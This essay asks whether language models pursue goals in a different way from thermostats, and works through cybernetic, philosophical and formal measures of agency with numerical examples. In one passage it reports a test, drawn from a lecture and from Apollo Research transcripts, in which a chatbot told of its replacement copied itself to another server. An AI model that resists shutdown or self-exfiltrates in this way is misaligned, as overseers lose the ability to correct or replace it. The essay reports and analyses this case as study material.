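# Whether language models differ in kind from thermostats in pursuing goals

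## How a thermostat and a language model each produce an output

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater or cooler on and off. A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, each time calculating the probability of every possible next piece and then picking one. People often describe both as having purposes, saying that the thermostat "tries" to keep the room at 24°C or that the chatbot "wants" to help. In the broad sense common in this debate, goal pursuit is behaviour directed at an outcome, whether or not the system is conscious. The dispute is over whether both systems pursue goals and, if only one does, what makes the difference.

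Some people think a language model is in effect a much bigger thermostat. The closest published view is in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which treats "wantlike" behaviour as a matter of degree. Its scale runs from thermostats through wasps and beavers to humans, and leaves out rocks because they do not steer towards anything. The essay acknowledges that a thermostat neither predicts nor learns. A personal newsletter, *feedback is all you need*, goes further and says that a thermostat has agency, though only a limited kind because it has a single feedback loop.

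In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, described a test in which researchers told a chatbot that they were going to replace it, and it copied itself to another server. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared this account with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy at all costs, and had supplied an email that announced the shutdown and explained how the model could copy itself. The transcripts weaken the case that the model had developed its own will to survive, but they do not settle whether it pursued the goal that the researchers gave it. A thermostat's target temperature of 24°C also comes from someone else.

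Other papers do not count thermostats as agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a formal theory of agents, places the thermostat below the minimum for agency because its threshold is fixed, it appraises nothing, and its response is hardwired. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in artificial intelligence extend agency to thermostats, but sets that usage aside as broad and metaphorical.

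The opposite view, that the thermostat has a goal and the model has none, is based on feedback control. A thermostat measures the temperature, acts to change it and measures again. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello similarly describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts brains, which evolved for layered feedback control, with agents built on language models, which developers first optimise for predicting text and only later adapt for control. Anyone who treats feedback control as the test for having a goal can conclude that a thermostat has one, in a small way, and that a bare text predictor does not.

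Part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. *The Embodied Hijack* sorts agency into five forms and finds that current chatbots have two of them (starting a causal chain, and goal-directed problem-solving), lack biological self-maintenance, only simulate social participation, and lack moral accountability in its core sense, so whether a chatbot is an agent depends on which form is meant. Another part of the disagreement is over method. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) separates an architectural approach, based on the internal organisation a system needs in order to act, from a behavioural approach, based on whether observers have to treat the system as an agent to make sense of what it does. Wong considers neither sufficient alone. People ascribe agency too freely based on behaviour, and would surely withdraw that judgement if they found no plausible mechanism behind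 the behaviour. The mechanisms are therefore a reasonable place to begin.

### One cycle of a thermostat

In summer, the temperature of an air-conditioned room might fall by 0.3°C a minute while the cooler runs and rise by 0.2°C a minute while it is off, because heat enters from outside. If the occupant turns the thermostat dial to 24°C, that temperature is the set point.

Suppose the room has warmed to 24.5°C. The sensor registers the temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the set point of 24°C. The difference, +0.5°C, is the error signal. An error this large closes the switch, and the current starts the cooler. As the room cools, the sensor's reading falls, and the thermostat repeats the comparison with a smaller error. When the reading reaches 23.5°C, the switch opens and the cooler stops. The room takes about 3.3 minutes to cool one degree at 0.3°C a minute and 5 minutes to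 warm back up at 0.2°C a minute, so each cycle lasts about 8.3 minutes and the cooler runs 40% of the time.

The band between 23.5 and 24.5°C prevents frequent starts, which waste power and wear out the compressor, the cooler's pump. In this room, a band *w* degrees wide gives a cycle of *w*/0.3 + *w*/0.2 minutes, or about 8.3 × *w*. A band of a tenth of a degree would therefore start the cooler every 50 seconds. With no band at all, any tiny fluctuation in the sensor reading around 24°C would flip the switch. The drawback of the band is that the room is nearly always a little off the set point.

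The band also gives the thermostat a very small memory, because the output depends on the position of the switch as well as the current temperature reading. At 24°C, the cooler is running if the temperature is falling and idle if it is rising.

A thermostat can control temperature without storing a number. As *The Road to Wanting* explains, the simplest thermostats use a bimetallic strip, which is two thin strips of different metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts when they warm, so the strip bends, and at a certain curvature it trips a switch. The essay's example is a house thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. Such a device "compares" temperatures only in that the bent metal either touches a contact or doesn't, and turning the dial changes the distance between the parts. A digital thermostat stores a number, such as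 24, and subtracts it from a reading, but the room's temperature would follow the same saw-tooth pattern with either device.

### One step of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units connected by numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines what happens when the model receives text. An example input is "The room is at 25°C and should be at 24°C, so the cooler should be".

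Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts every token's numbers based on other tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention links "it" with "class". After the last layer, the network gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

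Scores are not yet probabilities, as they can be negative and do not add up to one. A formula called the softmax converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the sampling temperature, a number the operator chooses. It controls how much more probable high-scoring tokens are than the rest, and so how random the choice is.

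To see the effect, imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| off | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| running | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The network computes the same scores in both columns, and only their conversion into probabilities differs. The token "on" is 2.7 times as probable as "off" at T = 1 and 7.4 times as probable at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score. The probabilities apply to pieces of text rather than actions, so "on" and "running" are separate alternatives, although a person would read them as the same instruction.

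The program then generates a random number between 0 and 1, lays the probabilities end to end along that interval, and picks the word whose stretch contains the number. If the number is 0.70, it falls just past the stretch for "on" at T = 1, so the program picks "off". At T = 0.5, the program picks "on" with the same number.

The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text to get the next token, a process called autoregression. A wrong token, such as "off" where "on" was correct, stays in the input for everything that follows, just as a correct one would. The loop stops when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text, or when it reaches a length limit. In ordinary use, the text changes from one step to the next but the weights stay the same.

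The weights come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, a program shows the network text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Another stage trains the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before the answer.

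Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer, from the fact that developers pretrain language models to predict tokens, that this is all the models do. The inference leaves out posttraining and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. This objection is fair, but it does not show that a full description would include pursuing goals.

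### The model, the chatbot and the agent

The phrase "language model" covers at least three different systems, and claims about goals that are true of one are often false of another. For instance, Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, uses "LLM" for a model together with a chatbot application. This usage is convenient and quite common, but it obscures the distinction between the model and the application, which matters here.

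The bare model is the network with its weights. Given the sentence about the room, it computes probabilities for the next token. A simple program picks a token according to those probabilities, and repeating this produces a continuation. The continuation might be just "on", but a base model might equally produce "on" followed by several paragraphs of made-up text, such as a hotel manual.

A chatbot is a posttrained model inside software that marks who is speaking, passes the user's message to the model and shows the reply. If a user asks about the room, the chatbot might answer that the cooler should be on, but the user decides whether to press the button. If the user later types in a new temperature, the chatbot has new information, but a person has done the acting and the measuring. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes the original ChatGPT and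 similar tools as able to hold a conversation but unable, at first, to perform actions themselves.

An agent combines a language model with a harness, which is ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results as text. If connected to the room, the harness would read the word "on", close the switch, wait a minute, read the sensor and append "The room is now at 24.7°C" to the model's input. The model would then receive the result of its output, whereas autoregression returns only the model's own words. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this combination of a predictive core and an engineered runtime "Cartesian agency" and locates a bottleneck where the two connect.

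Engineers have already used language models for a job close to a thermostat's. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), models switch a fan on or off and explain each command in words. A separate step checks each plan the model proposes, and if the plan is invalid, the software prompts the model for another. The two best-performing models could also use a physics simulator to test a sequence of actions over the next ten minutes before committing to one. When objectives competed, the researchers stated them only in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) studies similar designs, in which a model receives high-level goals, consults past data or a predictive tool, and outputs commands to the equipment with a short rationale.

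The harness can also keep records that outlast any single reply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a virtual town called Smallville. Each character has a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. A program stores the character's experiences in a "memory stream" and feeds the important ones to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. The plan can change in response to events during the day. The character's goal is stored in a file, and the language model has no copy of its own, so it is at least debatable whether any goal here belongs to the model or to the whole system.

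### What would count as a difference in kind

A thermostat and a language model differ in many ways, most of which have no bearing on goals. Here, a difference in kind is one that determines whether a system can pursue goals at all. A difference that affects only how well a system pursues a goal, or how many goals it can have, is a difference of degree. A more accurate sensor makes a better thermostat, and a second sensor and switch would let it control humidity as well, but neither change could give a goal to a system that had none.

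The standard is strict, since two systems can work on different principles and still both pursue goals. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) argues that human ancestors had a series of "qualitatively distinct" architectures for agency. In *The Evolution of Agency* he calls the agency of early vertebrates goal-directed, that of early mammals intentional, that of early apes rational, and that of early humans shared. Because the early vertebrates already had goals, the later changes in architecture are not differences in kind by the definition just given.

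Three features of a language model's output are the obvious candidates for a difference in kind from a thermostat's. The output can be random, whereas a thermostat always does the same thing for the same reading and switch position. It is also statistical, because the network produces probabilities learned from data. Hinton complained in his lecture about linguists who see "just some statistical correlations" in the chatbot's behavior. Finally, the output is text, whereas a thermostat opens or closes a circuit that acts on the room directly.

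In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that human beings consist of cells that are themselves mindless mechanisms, so anyone who grants free will to humans cannot deny it to an AI system merely because its parts are mechanical. List counts goal-directed action among the conditions of free will, and the same reasoning applies to goals. If this reasoning is sound, the role of randomness, statistics or text in a model's mechanism is not enough to rule out a goal. Anyone who thinks one of these features does rule it out has to explain why a system with that feature cannot have a goal.

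## What counts as pursuing a goal

Whether randomness, statistics or text rules out a goal depends on what having a goal requires. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have given several answers since the 1940s. In some accounts, having a goal depends only on what a system does. In others, it depends on whether talk of goals helps people understand or predict the system, which more recent work turns into a calculation. Several of these accounts use the thermostat as a test case, and they differ on whether it has a goal.

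### Behaviour directed at a final condition

The modern debate grew out of military engineering. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device during the Second World War to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one.

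*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives a general definition of purposeful behaviour that considers only an object's input and output, not what it is made of. The paper counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and calls the behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. It calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper classes all other active behaviour as purposeless, or random.

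Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow illustrated their definition with machines. People design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but the orderly movement of its hands isn't directed toward any particular final condition. Someone can aim a gun or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. A navy might use the gun and the torpedo with the same intention, so the difference must lie in how the machines operate. The three reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and saw no conflict between teleology and determinism.

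Rosenblueth and colleagues did not mention thermostats, although Pickering lists domestic thermostats among the feedback devices that engineers already knew. The thermostat in the example room seems to fit their definition, since the final condition is a match between the room's temperature and the position of the dial. The requirement that behaviour be active is a small difficulty. A thermostat on the wall only opens and closes a circuit, and Rosenblueth and colleagues class an object as passive if it only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does. On a strict reading, then, the purposeful object is the thermostat together with the cooler.

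A language model connected to the same cooler through a harness would meet the same criteria. A chatbot is harder to classify, because its final condition might be an answer that fits the user's question, and it is unclear whether a fit between two texts is a correlation "in time or in space". But the 1943 paper does not treat writing as a special case. Its example of something no machine could yet do is writing a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, which it includes among the narrow classes of behaviour that happen to be found only in organisms.

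In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the 1943 paper's definitions cover far too much. He pointed out that a static object "behaves" if other things move around it. The 1943 paper also never defines "correlation", which Taylor took to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, even the clock qualifies. If it runs down at midnight, it has reached a definite relation in time to midnight, and an observer can interpret its whole movement as directed to that end.

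Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, arguing that if purpose is to mean anything in science, observers must be able to recognise it from the act, without speculating about the nature of what acts. On this view, the concept applies to machines whenever they show the same observable traits as organisms. This is a reasonable defence of applying the concept to machines at all, but it helps less with the clock, because an observer still needs a rule for telling which final conditions count as goals.

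### Persistence and plasticity

A stricter behavioural account, associated with the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, requires a system to return to the same outcome after a disturbance (persistence) and to reach it from different starting points or by different means (plasticity). A wind-up clock that runs down at midnight fails this test, because an extra turn of the key makes it stop later and nothing corrects the delay.

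The thermostat passes because it brings the room to the same temperature band under different conditions. The cooler takes about 8 minutes to bring the room down to 23.5°C from 26°C, and about 22 minutes from 30°C. If someone leaves a door open, so that the room cools by only 0.1°C a minute, the cooler takes 25 minutes from 26°C but still reaches the same band. The thermostat is weak on "different means" because it has only one switch and no alternative if that switch jams.

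In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) treat these two properties as the minimum for any degree of intelligence. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. They hold that a thermostat has both properties and a chunk of granite has neither. For them, plasticity also means that others can change the system's goal, as an occupant does by turning the thermostat's dial. They list many further characteristics above this minimum, including learning, planning and language, but a system can lack most of them and still pursue a goal.

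A marble in a bowl is the standard problem for this account. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it rolls back if pushed away. It therefore shows persistence and plasticity, yet hardly anyone would say it is pursuing the bottom of the bowl. One way to exclude it is to restore the 1943 requirement that behaviour be active, since the marble supplies no energy of its own.

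Nagel proposed a different remedy, requiring the variables to be independent of each other. At any point on the side of the bowl, gravity and the slope fix the force that pulls the marble back, so the same displacement cannot occur with a different force. In the room, the laws of physics allow a temperature of 26°C with the cooler on or off. Only the thermostat connects the temperature to the cooler, and cutting its wire removes that connection without changing the laws of physics.

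The remedy works for the room as a whole, but the answer depends on which variables one compares. In a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, the temperature fixes the curvature of the strip as rigidly as the slope fixes the force on the marble. The independence appears only when one compares the temperature with the state of the cooler. This is a problem for anyone who wants a sharp boundary between systems with goals and systems without them. Levin and Resnik instead treat goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept, with typical characteristics rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. They hold that a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools such as control theory are good for predicting and controlling it.

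An experimenter could test a language model for persistence and plasticity in much the same way as a thermostat. With a model running the cooler, the experimenter would open the door, start from other temperatures, or jam the switch to see whether the model finds another way to cool the room. With a chatbot, the experimenter might change the subject and see whether the conversation comes back to the same outcome. The account requires only that the outcome recur, however the system works inside.

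### Goals as useful descriptions

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful, in his view, when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribed three beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. In the example room, the thermostat would believe at 24.5°C that the room is too hot, and would therefore start the cooler. At 24°C it would believe that the room is OK, but the cooler might still be running, so the three beliefs explain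 when the switch moves but not always which position it is in.

McCarthy did not think that any ascription is as good as any other. He listed conditions that a whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals should meet:

- The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as new observations come in.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
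- If the machine emits sentences, its assertions should be among its beliefs, unless it also has a goal that involves lying.
- An ascription with fewer beliefs is better than one with more, if both explain the same behaviour. This is why a stone gets none.

The list also allows for introspective beliefs, such as a program's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. The thermostat's beliefs meet the conditions that apply to it. They are consistent with one another, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal.

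Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest benefit, as McCarthy admitted, because anyone can understand a simple thermostat without mentioning beliefs. But the same three beliefs describe both a bimetallic thermostat and a digital one, even though their mechanisms differ. They also help with repairs. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, it is natural to say that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold but cannot do anything about it. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) compared a stone to the number zero and the thermostat to the number one, a trivial case that a good theory should still include.

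McCarthy's condition about sentences applies directly to a language model. If a chatbot states that the cooler should be on, someone using his method treats the statement as evidence of a belief and looks for a goal that making the statement would further. Text therefore gives that person more evidence, but also more to explain. If the chatbot contradicts itself about the same room, the ascription of beliefs and goals becomes worse.

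In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs. He argued that a theory of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. In his view, a theory that gives thermostats beliefs in the same sense as people loses the distinction between minds and everything else, which it was supposed to explain. The objection is strong if "belief" means what it means for people. It is weaker against the claim that thermostats have goals, if having a goal only means behaving in a way directed at an outcome, because that doesn't require a mind.

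The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the practice that Searle rejected. Dennett called predicting a system's behaviour from its physical makeup the physical stance, and predicting it from what the system is designed to do the design stance. A person who sets an alarm clock takes the design stance and doesn't need to know whether the clock contains springs or circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In the essay *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claimed that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way.

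*True Believers* also explains why a more complex thermostat justifies a richer description. Little in the simplest thermostat ties its states to heat, so it could be unhooked from the furnace and connected to the water supply of a tank, and the same mechanism would then be "about" the water level. Dennett then imagined adding features such as an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear through which people can tell it how cold it is, and some facts about geography. With each addition, the device would make sense in fewer other situations. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, and it becomes reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about a particular room and its temperature. Dennett saw no particular moment at which real beliefs appear.

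McCarthy made a similar point with an analogy to codebreaking. Codebreakers almost never find two solutions to the same message unless it is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message because several readings fit it equally well. If Dennett is right, a thermostat and a language model differ in degree, by how much their behaviour narrows down the readings. Dennett's test is whether people predict a language model better by treating it as an agent with a goal than by other means available to them, such as using the fact that developers trained it to continue text.

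### Comparing the agent and the device

"Better predicted" can be made exact. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two sets of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis is a rule that says directly which output follows which input. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts whatever actions would serve it. If both sets are equally credible at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

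P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the weighted average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the system's actions, and M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses. The set of hypotheses that predicted the actions better becomes more probable.

The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were tables that predicted the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell in front. The agent hypotheses had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The results table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

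| Movement of the triangle | Device hypotheses | Agent hypotheses | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

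The straight run to the balloon favours the agent hypotheses by about 940 to 1. The wasteful route shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent if its goal is hard enough to reach by accident. Purely random movement fits neither description well. The method can also handle a system whose goal changes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, agent hypotheses with a single goal did worse than the device hypotheses, but those that allowed an occasional switch did much better.

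Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat informally, citing Dennett's view that it is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They place it on a "knife edge" because the device description, "if temperature is below the command, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "make sure the temperature is close to the command". Their method would therefore leave it more or less open whether the thermostat is a device or an agent.

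Another of the paper's examples, AlphaGo, is closer to a language model. This Go-playing program contains a neural network that can play at a high level without searching ahead, simply by mapping a board position to a move. Describing the network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is a very short description and predicts a good deal of its behavior. A language model is also a network with a very long list of weights. To count as an agent on this test, it would need a goal that is short to state and predicts its outputs well. Only mapping inputs to outputs would not disqualify it, since AlphaGo's network does the same.

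### Changing what an action does

A system can, by accident, behave exactly as a goal would require. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly count such a rock as an agent, because it considers only what the system actually does. They add that the method is of little use in simple cases, such as a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of the behaviour is already so short that naming a goal cannot shorten it.

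Their own definition of an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

The test is a series of interventions on a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, its mechanism, which describes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an action is the system's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism W̃ from *w* to *w*′, holds all the others fixed, and checks whether the policy D̃ changes:

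P(D̃ | do(W̃ = *w*, others fixed)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(W̃ = *w*′, others fixed))

The word "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of observing it. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90% of the time. Ice sometimes makes the mouse slip the wrong way. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts to go left. The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse now stops adapting to the position of the cheese, it had been adapting because its choice affected where it ended up. In a further intervention, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

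Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The equivalent test in the example room would replace the cooler with a heater. When the room reaches 24.5°C, the thermostat closes the switch as before, but this now warms the room, which keeps the switch closed and the heater running. Once built, the thermostat does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent on this account. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. On this view, much of a simple system's goal-directedness comes from the process that made it.

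They reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and generally no longer adapts.

A language model's weights are also frozen in ordinary use, which suggests the same answer. But if a person tells the model that someone has replaced the cooler with a heater, the model may give the opposite command at 24.5°C with the same weights. Its policy has changed if the policy is the mapping from temperatures to commands, but not if it is the complete mapping from every possible text to an output. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell humans about such changes in natural language, and they count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt. It would be odd to count the unchanging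 complete mapping against the model without asking whether a person's brain could be described in the same way.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of functional agency on this definition. The concept covers what a system does and leaves aside what, if anything, it experiences. To apply the definition to a language model, a researcher would have to change what the model's commands do, show the model the new results, and check whether its commands change.

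### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a number instead. They took up Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour, and measured how much it helps compared with guessing at random. For a single decision *D* in a situation *S*, with *n* possible actions, the score is:

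MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and E means the average over what the system actually does. The prediction π_β comes from a model of a system that pursues the goal with some level of competence:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is how well action *d* is expected to serve the goal in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all possible actions *d*′. The formula has the same form as the softmax in a language model, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 the imagined system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the real system's actions, so it does not assume that the system is good at reaching its goal.

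Suppose that a controller in the example room makes one decision, whether to turn the cooler on or off, and that the room is equally likely to start at 24.5°C or 23.5°C. The goal is for the room to be closer to 24°C a minute later, and the controller scores +1 if it is and −1 if it is not. At 24.5°C, "on" is right, because running the cooler brings the room to 24.2°C, while leaving it off lets the room warm to 24.7°C. At 23.5°C, "off" is right.

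A thermostat gives the right command every time, so its goal predicts each command with probability 1, and the log-probability is ln 1 = 0. Random guessing between two actions scores ln(1/2) = −0.69. The thermostat's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is the highest possible for one decision between two actions. A controller that is right 80% of the time has the same MEG as a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, an example MacDermott and colleagues work out in full. The best-fitting β is ln 2, the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

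The same test applies to the language model with the three-word vocabulary. Suppose the harness treats "on" and "running" as the same command, and the model is equally reliable when the room is too cool.

| Controller | Right command | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0 |
| Language model, T = 1 | 75.5% | 0.14 |
| Language model, T = 0.5 | 88.3% | 0.33 |
| Language model, T = 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
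| Thermostat | 100% | 0.69 |

The measure does not distinguish between the thermostat and the model at T = 0, although one contains a switch and the other a neural network. At higher sampling temperatures, the model's score is lower but still above zero. Tasks with more decisions or more possible actions allow higher scores, because success at them is less likely to be a coincidence.

The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues ran simulated agents in a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew them towards it. The scores fell towards zero as the agents' actions became more random. They also fell when more squares counted as the goal, even for agents that played perfectly. Keeping a room somewhere between 10 and 40°C would be weak evidence of a goal for the same reason.

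MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions cannot affect. A bare model with no connection to the cooler scores zero for the room's temperature, and so does a chatbot whose advice the occupant ignores. If a harness carries out the model's commands, the score can rise without any change to the network. They warn against using the model's own text as the goal, because any deterministic system counts as maximally directed at its own actions if the choice of goals is wide enough. The test is informative only when the goal is something that the text brings about.

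A thermostat whose switch is wired backwards gets the same standard score, 0.69, as one that works. Its cooler runs at 23.5°C and stays off at 24.5°C, so the temperature moves away from 24°C every time. The score is the same because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead. They also acknowledge that a goal can predict behaviour well in one setting and fail in another, and suggest that interventions like those used by Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

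The three formal tests thus give different results for the thermostat. One leaves its status undecided, one does not count it as an agent unless we include its makers, and one rates it as goal-directed as the task allows. All three are based on the same understanding of how a thermostat works, so more facts about its mechanism would not settle the matter. None of the accounts requires a system to be deterministic, disqualifies it for using probabilities, or excludes text output, although several mention these features, as the last column of the table shows.

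| Account | Condition | Thermostat | What it asks of a language model | Determinism, probability or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | An observer can interpret active behaviour as directed to a final condition | Qualifies, at least together with the cooler | Is there a final condition that its behaviour leads to? | Compatible with determinism; "random" is the label for behaviour without a goal |
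| Sommerhoff and Nagel | Persistence and plasticity; Nagel adds independent variables | Qualifies | Does the same outcome recur after disturbances and from other starting points? | None in the condition |
| McCarthy | A consistent, economical set of beliefs and goals explains the behaviour | Three beliefs and one goal | Do its actions and statements fit one such set? | Sentences count as evidence of beliefs |
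| Dennett | Treating the system as a rational agent reliably predicts it | The simplest case | Does a goal predict it better than other available methods? | None in the condition |
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent hypotheses predict the actions better than device hypotheses | On the "knife edge" | Is there a simple goal that predicts its outputs? | Both sets of hypotheses assign probabilities to actions |
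| Kenton and colleagues | The policy would change if its effects changed | Only together with its creation process | Do its commands change when it learns that they have new effects? | Allows random decisions |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal predicts the actions better than chance, to a measurable degree | Highest possible score in the example | Does a goal outside the text predict what it writes? | Uses probabilities throughout; warns against taking the text itself as the goal |

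## Whether text generation corrects errors as a thermostat does

Several accounts that attribute a goal to a thermostat rely on its feedback loop. A language model also has a loop, because autoregression adds each new token to its input. The newsletter *feedback is all you need*, which attributes agency to thermostats, treats whether GPT-4 has agency as a question of where its feedback is. The answer depends on what counts as feedback.

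### Returning output and correcting error

Rosenblueth and colleagues noted in 1943 that engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input. Their example is an electrical amplifier whose returned signal has the same sign as the original, so it adds to the input rather than correcting an error. A microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker squeals for this reason. In the restricted sense, which they called negative feedback, the machine's remaining distance from a goal controls what it does next. A thermostat's feedback is negative because its error signal shrinks as the cooler runs.

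Autoregression is feedback in the broad sense, but it is harder to say whether it is negative feedback, because the procedure doesn't determine whether later tokens correct an error or build on it. Suppose a model must output whether the cooler should be on or off in a room at 25°C with a target of 24°C, and the random draw produces "off". The next tokens might build on the mistake ("because the room is already cool enough") or correct it ("no, 25 is above 24, so it should be on"), even though the program returned the same wrong token to the input in both cases. An amplifier's circuit determines whether the returned signal adds or subtracts, whereas in a language model the effect depends on the weights and the rest of the text.

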